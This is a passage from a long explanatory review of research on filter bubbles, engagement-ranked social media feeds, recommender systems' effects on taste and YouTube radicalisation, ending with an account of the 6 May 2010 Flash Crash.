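Even on one site with one set of people, the result can depend on which connections researchers map. Hartmann and colleagues mention a study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter that found separate camps in one map of their relations but not in the map of who retweeted whom. The result can also depend on what researchers score. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 Facebook study, discusses data from 2020 in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. If researchers score whole websites, a link to YouTube counts as politically mixed because people of all political leanings link to the site, even though the video may be fiercely partisan. Messing prefers to score each link separately, which reveals this partisanship.

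The 76 studies are decent evidence that like-minded people cluster online, although Hartmann and colleagues warn that studies with negative findings may have been harder to publish. The 76 studies are weak evidence that personalisation causes this clustering. Messing himself reports that Facebook's ranking in 2020 showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

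Bruns thinks the trouble began with the concept, because neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms clearly. Each team of researchers has had to invent its own definition, so their results don't form a consistent picture. He also suspects that people who write about politics for a living overestimate how central it is to other people's online lives. In a 2016 survey he cites, only 23 percent of Facebook users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment* goes further and recommends dropping both metaphors.

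Bruns's revised definition of a filter bubble is a group whose members choose to communicate mainly with each other. This definition doesn't involve algorithms, so a study that uses it could find bubbles everywhere, or nowhere, without testing Pariser's claim.

### The case for Pariser

Averages can hide small groups of people who get one-sided news. The Reuters Institute estimates that 6 to 8 percent of the British public get their online news only from one political side. In most of the other countries in a seven-country survey from 2020, the share was around 5 percent, but in the United States it was more than 10 percent, which amounts to many millions of voters. Before Germany's 2017 election, followers of most parties' Facebook pages overlapped on pages about sport, entertainment and news, while followers of the far-right AfD overlapped little with the others and concentrated on anti-migrant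 topics. Small groups like this can matter a great deal in politics, but the evidence suggests that most of their members chose to be in them.

The better argument is that the platforms have changed. The Google audit warned that its findings might hold only for a short time. In the Facebook study, people's friends did most of the narrowing but also supplied most of the variety, because they included colleagues and cousins whom people would never have picked for their politics. TikTok relies much more on an algorithm to choose what people watch, so acquaintances do less to keep the mix broad. Hartmann and colleagues, whose review stops at the end of 2023, found only a few studies of short-video services. One of them, covering TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and another Chinese service, Bilibili, concluded that the feeds did encourage people to cluster with like-minded users. Audits of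 ten ranked links also don't carry over to an AI assistant that writes a single answer.

The evidence is also geographically uneven. Of the 129 studies, 54 concerned the United States, four China, two Brazil, and none India or any African country, partly because the review included only work in English. More studies from other countries wouldn't necessarily support Pariser, since those from Germany, France and the Netherlands found echo chambers less often than American and British ones did. But the Reuters Institute attributes Europe's mixed news diets partly to public broadcasters that almost everyone uses, so the findings could be quite different in countries without them.

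### What Pariser thought ten years later

In March 2021 the news site The Markup released a tool that compared the Facebook feeds of different groups, using data from more than 2,500 volunteers. Trump voters saw a speech by Trump and a post about "cancel culture", while Biden voters saw articles about Biden and vaccine distribution. As Pariser himself observed, the tool picked out the material that differed most. It also couldn't distinguish the effect of Facebook's algorithm from the effect of what the volunteers' friends shared.

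In the accompanying interview, *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), The Markup asked Pariser whether things were worse than he had predicted, and he said they were "about as bad as I thought". But he now thought he had paid too much attention to content and too little to relationships. Few people see one extremist video and sign up, he said, but people do fall into communities, and platforms' recommendations help to determine which ones. A person with close friends in both parties might resist whatever the algorithm served.

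He also changed his mind about the remedy for filter bubbles. In the book, he had assumed that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. By 2021 he called this naive, because liberals tend to see the most inflammatory clips, which confirm their low opinion of the channel and its viewers.

These are large concessions. If relationships matter more than which articles people see, the ranking of articles was never the main danger, and if seeing the other side can make people more hostile, a mixed feed is not obviously better than a narrow one. Pariser's revised argument may be closer to the truth, but it is much harder to test, and an audit of search results hardly tests it. He also named causes unrelated to ranking, such as Americans increasingly living near people like themselves. "About as bad as I thought" reads more as a judgement on the state of American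 politics than on whether personalisation had caused it.

### Verdict

Pariser's warning that filters could seal people off did not come true for political news on Google, or on Facebook as it worked between 2014 and 2020. Researchers recorded what real people saw, using methods that would have detected this isolation if it had occurred.

Pariser's milder claim, that ranking tilts what people see towards their own side, was partly right. On Facebook in 2014, the effect was 5 to 8 percent, though the 2020 data suggest the opposite. A minority of people also have one-sided news diets, but mostly by choice, which fits Sunstein's warning better than Pariser's. The question is unresolved for algorithmic video feeds and for most countries outside Europe and North America.

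## Do ranked feeds change what people believe or how they feel about opponents?

A feed can show someone a balanced mix of political posts and still make them angrier, or change their opinions, by which posts it ranks first. Pariser's claim that personalisation affects how people think could therefore be true even if hardly anyone is in a filter bubble.

### How a feed can favour arguments

Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, replies or viewing time they are predicted to draw. X published much of its ranking code in March 2023, so outsiders know its system fairly well. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system collects about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the person follows and the rest from accounts they don't. A simple model narrows the pool. A larger one then estimates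 how likely the person is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post, among other actions. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In the 2023 code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5.

Suppose a feed scores posts by multiplying the chance of each reaction by a weight, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and adding the results. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2 percent chance of reposting it and a 0.2 percent chance of replying. Leaving out other reactions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.10. A politician's insult has only a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a repost, but a 2 percent chance of a reply, because the user may want to argue. The formula counts angry replies the same as friendly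 ones, so the insult scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.27, or about 0.29, and appears well above the photo.

This is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble, because the feed may show people their political opponents often, at their most infuriating.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared X's ranked and chronological feeds for the same 806 users, collected at the same time in February 2023. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts attacking the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

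A second study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured personal values rather than anger. It surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values from a standard psychological list, such as tradition, security and caring for others. In September and October 2024, a browser extension recorded what they saw in both feeds, and an AI model rated the values each post expressed. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the accounts people followed mostly posted things that matched their values, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies matched less closely, and Democrats' replies conflicted slightly with their values.

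*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 percent of all interactions. The researchers suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm, which weights replies heavily, shows them more such posts. The team observed people's feeds without changing them, so the loop is a plausible inference. The researchers also wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein told Gault that this party difference might instead arise because X has more right-wing content.

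Li and Gao give a reason to be careful about treating replies as a sign of anger. In their 2024 election posts, replies made up 33 percent of engagement with posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46 percent for posts linking to reliable ones. They consider a reply more thoughtful than a like because it takes more effort. In their simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it.

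X has since cut the weight of a reply to 5, according to figures it published in August 2026. If the other weights stayed the same, the insult in the example above would still beat the photo, by about 0.12 to 0.08. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm after the study came out and now recommended about a tenth as much "ragebait". That figure did not come from an audit.

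Epstein's team has also built an extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user claims to hold. He concedes in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that this could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes. A tool meant to reduce anger might therefore create something much like the bubble Pariser described.

### Three months on a different Facebook

A feed full of provocative posts does not necessarily change anyone's politics. The largest tests of this ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm.

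Guess and colleagues found that the change had large effects on what people did and saw, but no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less that was uncivil or contained slurs. The drop in uncivil content fits the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility.

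Over the same three months, Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment on like-minded sources, with 23,377 participants. For about half of them, Facebook's algorithm ranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower, including nonpolitical posts. On a typical day, people with the ordinary feed viewed 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people with the altered feed viewed 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. People with the altered feed also saw more from sources on the other side, and the increase was larger for sources with no clear leaning.

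None of the eight attitudes that the team had chosen in advance changed measurably. These included affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other), how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out even quite small effects, down to 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 55th place.

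Attitudes may not have changed partly because political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, which left little to alter. Another possible reason is that people reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained. The researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it for an ethical reason, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a bigger effect.

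### The emergency changes

During the experiment by Guess and colleagues, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed algorithm to limit false claims of election fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less of this kind of content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures may have caused much of that difference, although most of their exact dates and effects are not public.

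This criticism is most serious for Guess and colleagues' finding on misinformation, but it also applies to their null result on attitudes. For roughly the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, they compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm, so the result is weaker evidence about the normal one. The problem is probably smaller for Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups used Facebook's ranking and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

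Guess and colleagues wrote in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, they acknowledged again in their reply to the critics that the results "might have been different" had Facebook changed its algorithm in another way. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, argues that the omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data. Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse Meta of trying to influence the study, but they point out that a company could improve its image by making such changes if it knew that researchers were watching.

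Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the research showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs". That claim would have been too strong even without the emergency changes, because the experiment took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and nobody had tested what happens when people start using one.

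### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching to the ranked feed and of switching away from it, without help from X. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

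About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. The researchers had some of them switch to the ranked feed and compared them with those who stayed on the chronological one. The other three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, and the researchers compared those who had to switch it off with those who kept it. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

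| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account on X | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the estimated effects of switching the algorithm off is distinguishable from zero. The team also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. Affective polarisation (hostility to the other side) and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

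The evidence for this shift is good but not overwhelming. It depends on the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, and the results for single questions are only moderately strong. The combined index is more convincing, because a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand if the algorithm had no effect. Most of the shift seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

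### Why switching it off did nothing

The ranked feed showed people accounts they had not chosen to follow. News organisations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 percent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. Conservative posts increased more than liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative activists.

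A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so someone who turns the algorithm off still reads posts from accounts they followed while it was on. The researchers worked out what each participant's chronological feed would contain after the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

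This undermines the most reassuring reading of the Meta experiments. By 2020, many Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed and may have joined groups or followed pages because of it. Removing the algorithm for three months would not undo those choices, so the experiment could have found no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's politics. The explanation also fits studies in which people left Facebook altogether and so lost contact with the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivation reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 deactivation study, people who left Facebook reported slightly less net support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

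However, none of this proves that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's views. Friends matter more on Facebook than on X, so there may have been fewer new political accounts to follow. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed were also older and better educated than the other participants, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality as the cause. Their evidence about newly followed accounts comes from a smaller group, which included only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed.

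Feelings towards opponents can also shift if researchers target them directly. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts up or down within X's ranked feed if they expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. This changed users' affective polarisation. The null result on X could be compatible with this finding if hostile posts affect how people feel but X's two feeds didn't differ enough in hostility for a survey to detect the effect. The two feeds also differed in many other ways, some of which may have had the opposite effect.

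### Does the algorithm prefer conservatives?

Twitter's algorithm already tilted right before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so the rightward shift on X in 2023 does not by itself show that he tilted it. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, summarise an experiment by Huszár and colleagues (2022), a team of Twitter employees and academics, that gave about 2 million users a chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the ranked one favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though the team found no sign that it favoured extreme groups.

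Efstratiou and colleagues looked for the reason in the feeds that Milli's team had collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts again gained the most from the algorithm, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk replied to it or reposted it. Among 376 participants, half on the left and half on the right, Musk's own posts appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones.

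These are correlations from a few weeks of data, and Musk's attention can't explain what happened before he owned the company. Still, they suggest that the algorithm promoted provocative posts, and that conservative accounts happened to post more of them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, made a similar point about Gauthier's experiment. He thought the same kind of ranking could push opinions in another direction in another country, with different people posting.

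The same data also count against the idea of the filter bubble. Left- and right-leaning participants had more accounts in common in their ranked feeds than in their chronological feeds, which reflected their own choices.

### What ranking does to the people who post

These experiments all measure how a feed affects its readers. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that it also affects the people who post, because they can see which of their messages spread. If indignant messages spread furthest, some people will write more of them, and others who prefer a calmer tone may get little attention and give up. Over time, this changes the posts available to everybody, including people who never use a ranked feed.

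Comparing people who have ranked feeds with people who have chronological ones can't show whether ranking has changed what people post, because both groups see posts from the same pool. A person whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed in 2020 was still reading posts by friends and page owners who had spent years learning what Facebook rewarded.

His article is a commentary, and its argument is plausible but not proven. Efstratiou and colleagues provide some support for the first step, since they found that accounts that posted more agitating material gained more visibility. They also note that X later began to pay users for popular posts, which strengthens the incentive. The second step, that people change what they write in response, needs different evidence. Researchers could follow the same accounts before and after a platform changes its ranking, or compare platforms that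 reward different things.

### Verdict

Pariser feared that people would grow more partisan because a program kept other opinions from them. Nyhan and colleagues' three-month experiment on Facebook did not support this, but no experiment has run for the years that a slower effect might take to build up.

His broader claim, that personalisation can affect how people think, has partly held up. In 2023, X's algorithm moved some opinions slightly to the right, mainly by introducing people to new voices rather than shutting out old ones. The best evidence comes from one platform in one country, so the direction and size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

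Researchers have not settled whether engagement ranking has made political opponents dislike each other more. Hostile posts can affect those feelings, but neither Facebook's ordinary feed nor X's had a detectable effect on them in experiments lasting up to three months. If Clementson is right, experiments on individual readers could keep showing no effect even as public debate becomes angrier.

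## Did recommender systems narrow taste or lead viewers to extreme material?

Pariser expected personalised services to keep giving people more of the same, and Slavin thought a single program might come to decide most of what people watch. Both were talking about taste in general, including films, books and music. A later fear was that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extreme videos. That would change what people watch, whereas Pariser worried that people's choices would stay the same. A program could have both effects on different people, but evidence for one fear isn't evidence for the other.

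### How a recommender can widen choice and still favour hits

Pandora recommended songs by comparing descriptions of them. Most online shops instead use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought or liked. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is the best-known example. The program can recommend a Victorian ghost story because people with similar purchases tended to buy it, without using any description of the book. This makes the method easy to use for any kind of product, but it can't recommend a book that almost nobody has bought, even to someone who would love it.

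Chris Anderson, who wrote *The Long Tail*, expected recommenders to move people from familiar hits to unfamiliar niches. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) argued that some popular designs could push customers toward hits instead, without their noticing.

Suppose four people each read two books a year, and all eight books are different. A recommender then leads them to read three each: one they choose themselves and two that it recommends to all four. Everyone now reads more widely, but the group reads six titles instead of eight, and the two recommended titles account for eight of the twelve books read.

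Fleder and Hosanagar's simplest model has two products and a program that always recommends whichever has sold more. In one example, customers left alone would choose the first product 70 percent of the time, and half of all purchases follow the recommendation. If the first product gets ahead, it ends up with 85 percent of sales, 35 points from purchases people decide for themselves and 50 from the recommendation. But about 27 percent of the time, early luck puts the second product ahead and the recommendations keep it there, leaving the first with 35 percent of sales.

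They also simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, first without recommendations and then with them. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are, from 0 if every product sells equally to close to 1 if a few products take nearly all the sales.

| | No recommendations | Plain filter | Filter that marks down hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of sales (Gini) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
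| Products each person knew about | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each person bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the plain filter, people heard of more products but bought fewer different ones. Only the filter that gave hits less weight produced the pattern in the book example, in which each person bought a wider range of products while sales became more concentrated. It did so only when the recommendations were persuasive. When they just made people aware of a product, the same filter spread sales out slightly.

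A list of the five best-sellers concentrated sales more than either filter did, with a Gini coefficient of 0.85. So a recommender could make a culture more varied if it replaces a best-seller list, but less varied if it is added to a shop that had no list.

### Shoppers, film fans and listeners

The best test of the concentration argument is a randomised experiment that a large retailer ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed the results in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* The experiment covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw items that other customers had bought along with the one on the screen, and about 125,000 saw items that others had viewed along with it.

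Both panels concentrated sales. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory (a group of products such as speakers) rose from 2.2 to 5.6 percent of sales, and the top five rose from 10 to 14.5 percent. Niche products sold more than they had without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained more.

Individual shoppers in the experiment did not consistently buy a narrower or wider range of items, but most buyers bought only one item, so the experiment could not easily have detected such a change.

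Longer records are more useful for finding out whether people get stuck in narrow tastes. Nguyen (2014) describes a study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. The researchers divided each person's ratings into blocks of ten films and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They then compared people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never took any.

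The recommendations became less varied over time, as Pariser would have predicted, and so did the films people rated. But the variety of films fell less among people who followed the recommendations than among people who ignored them. Nguyen's explanation, in Communications of the ACM, was that a film takes two or three hours to watch, so people avoid unfamiliar ones until a high-confidence prediction makes the risk seem worth taking.

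Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so the followers may have been more adventurous to begin with. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers some support for the more favourable reading. In its simulation, people's choices narrow even without a recommender. Recommendations reduce this narrowing but make different people's choices more alike.

Spotify's data give more reason to think that recommenders narrow taste. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied over 100 million users who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. It used about 850 million playlists to build a map that placed songs close together if people often put them in the same playlist. Listeners counted as diverse if their songs were scattered across the map rather than clustered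 together.

Anderson and colleagues found that almost everyone's listening on Spotify was more varied when they picked the music themselves than when Spotify picked it. People whose range grew between July 2018 and July 2019 also tended to shift from Spotify's selections towards their own playlists. The researchers say they have not shown that Spotify's selections caused these differences, and people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. The study's "programmed" category, meaning music picked by Spotify, also includes playlists made by Spotify's editors, so it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

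Some later papers cite this study for claims its data can't support. For example, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) cites it as evidence that Twitter's ranked timeline reduced diversity in 2016, but the study's data come from Spotify.

A randomised experiment with podcasts on Spotify gives firmer evidence of cause. Some users got suggestions based on their music, while others got the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. The personalised suggestions narrowed individual users' podcast listening but made listening across all users more varied. This overall effect is the opposite of the concentration at the Canadian retailer, probably because Spotify's comparison group saw a popularity list rather than no recommendations.

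Simulations don't settle whether recommender systems narrow individual taste. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 customers and found that repeatedly retraining a recommender on people's choices broadened individual buying while concentrating demand on popular items. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) found that recommendations based on past consumption had no significant effect on the variety of each person's choices but made different people's choices more alike. Both results depend on assumptions about how people choose without recommendations.

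Older media didn't offer great variety either. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with what popular French radio stations played over the same period. The stations usually repeated songs more than the listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. The effect of recommendations also depended strongly on the kind of listener, and playlists made by human editors could have the opposite effect on variety from algorithmic recommendations.

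Lee and Hosanagar give the same figure as Slavin, 60 percent, for the share of Netflix choices that originate from recommendations. The figure includes films people would have found anyway, so it overstates how much the software influenced their choices.

Spotify, at least, has a commercial reason to avoid narrowing people's taste. Anderson and colleagues found that, among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with the broadest taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. This doesn't show that broader listening made them stay.

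### From far-right channels to the "rabbit hole"

The fear about YouTube began with a fairly limited finding. In *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole* (2015), O'Callaghan and colleagues started from far-right channels in English and German and examined which other channels YouTube's related videos led to. Someone who opened a far-right video was likely to be offered more far-right material, and could be immersed in it within a few clicks. This resembles Pariser's filter bubble. But the researchers started from channels that were already extreme, and they mapped suggestions rather than viewers, so they could not say how many people followed the suggestions.

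In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalising tools of the century, because a program built to keep people watching had learned to offer them something more extreme each time. After she watched videos of Trump rallies, YouTube began to recommend white supremacist material to her. She noticed the same escalation on harmless subjects, with videos about jogging leading to videos about ultramarathons.

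Tufekci's account is right only if recommendations take many people from ordinary videos to extreme ones and the extreme videos then change those viewers' beliefs. O'Callaghan's study did not test either step.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tried to trace how users reached extreme material. It covered 330,925 videos from 349 channels, including mainstream media and three groups of political channels. The most extreme group, the "alt-right", promoted white nationalism. The "alt-lite" flirted with white nationalist ideas while disowning them, and "Intellectual Dark Web" commentators discussed contentious subjects such as race without endorsing extremism. More than 72 million comments showed users consistently moving from commenting on the milder channels to commenting on the more extreme ones.

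But a comment doesn't show whether someone found a video through YouTube's suggestions, a friend's link or an interest they were developing anyway. The researchers therefore also examined more than 2 million recommendations. Alt-lite material was easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. YouTube's suggestions could thus lead viewers to alt-right videos, though less directly than Tufekci described.

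*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used better data on viewers, the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Viewers of far-right content were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube, and they tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations were systematically responsible for their viewing.

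Browsing records show the videos people opened but not the suggestions they ignored, and a panel of 300,000 people could still miss a rare but serious effect. If a recommender radicalised one viewer in 100,000, the effect would hardly show up in the panel, but it would matter a great deal on a site as large as YouTube.

### Testing a system that has changed

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. That December, it said Americans were spending 70 percent less time, on average, watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. If that figure is accurate, an audit from 2020 or later could find YouTube harmless even if Tufekci was right in 2018.

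This objection applies to much of the most reassuring evidence. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen and colleagues combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 6 percent watched at least one video from an extremist channel. Most of the viewing came from a small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment, and they often arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites. People who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them. Chen and colleagues say YouTube's 2019 changes may be the reason.

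*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating the recommender's effect. Automated accounts first copied a real person's viewing history. Some then kept copying that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for accounts that had copied heavy partisan viewers. When an account switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting the account's earlier partisan viewing after about 30 videos.

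These comparison accounts used histories from real people, which addresses an important objection to ordinary sock puppets. They still show only what YouTube did after 2019. That limit matters less for Liu and colleagues' null result, because they deliberately made their suggestions more slanted than YouTube's, but their result covers only single sittings.

Less evidence about the old system survives than the number of studies suggests. Even Ribeiro's team collected its recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had begun its changes. The comments in that study go back further, as do three of the four years of browsing records in Hosseinmardi's first study. The comments are consistent with viewers moving toward extreme material, but the browsing records give little evidence that the algorithm caused it. Outsiders can't rerun the old algorithm on the old videos, though YouTube's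 own logs from before 2019 could show which suggestions people received and which they accepted.

YouTube's figure of 70 percent, if right, reflects an achievement, but it doesn't show that critics such as Tufekci averted any radicalisation, because much borderline material, like fake cures, has nothing to do with political extremism.

Short-video apps need separate tests because the next video plays without the viewer picking it from a list. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues set up fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia that watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more material from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. This shows that such a feed can treat the two parties differently,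 but partisan videos are not necessarily extreme, and a study of fake accounts cannot measure whether the feed changes viewers' opinions.

### Verdict

The warning about taste came partly true. In a large randomised experiment, collaborative filtering concentrated sales on popular products compared with no recommendations, though the experiment covered only one retailer for two weeks. Pariser's version, in which each person keeps getting the same kind of material, has weaker support. The podcast experiment fits it, the MovieLens study points the other way, and the retail experiment found no consistent change. Where recommenders do narrow culture, they often make people more alike, which is nearly the opposite of putting each person in a private bubble.

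O'Callaghan's early finding that far-right videos on YouTube led to suggestions of more far-right videos was sound. The evidence does not support the popular claim that recommendations drew large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremism on YouTube since 2019. Whether they did so before 2019 is unresolved, though the browsing records make a large effect unlikely. The claim is also unresolved for short-video feeds.

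## Did trading algorithms make crashes more common?

Programs in financial markets trade with each other faster than people can step in, and critics feared that a small disturbance could grow into a crash before anyone noticed. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was their main example.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The May 2010 crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, and investors used them to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

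At 2.32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

The 9 percent rule depends on trading volume, which is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 30,000, and the program would sell 2,700 even with no new buyers. Fast traders did pass contracts around this way. According to Haldane, 27,000 contracts changed hands in one 14-second stretch, for a net purchase of only 200.

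Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the shares in the index, or funds that held those shares, to profit from the gap in price. By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 were left in the E-mini market, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, then stopped trading for five seconds, as it is designed to do when prices are about to cascade. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

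Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2.40 levels. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $40 to one cent. Sotheby's, the auction house, rose from $34 to $99,999.99. Market-makers had to display a price at all times, and some did so with "stub quotes", prices so extreme that they never expected anyone to trade at them. Once the other orders had gone, only the stub quotes were left. Many of the sellers were ordinary customers who had left instructions to sell if a price dropped too far.

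By 3.08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level and most shares had recovered. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### The argument over causes

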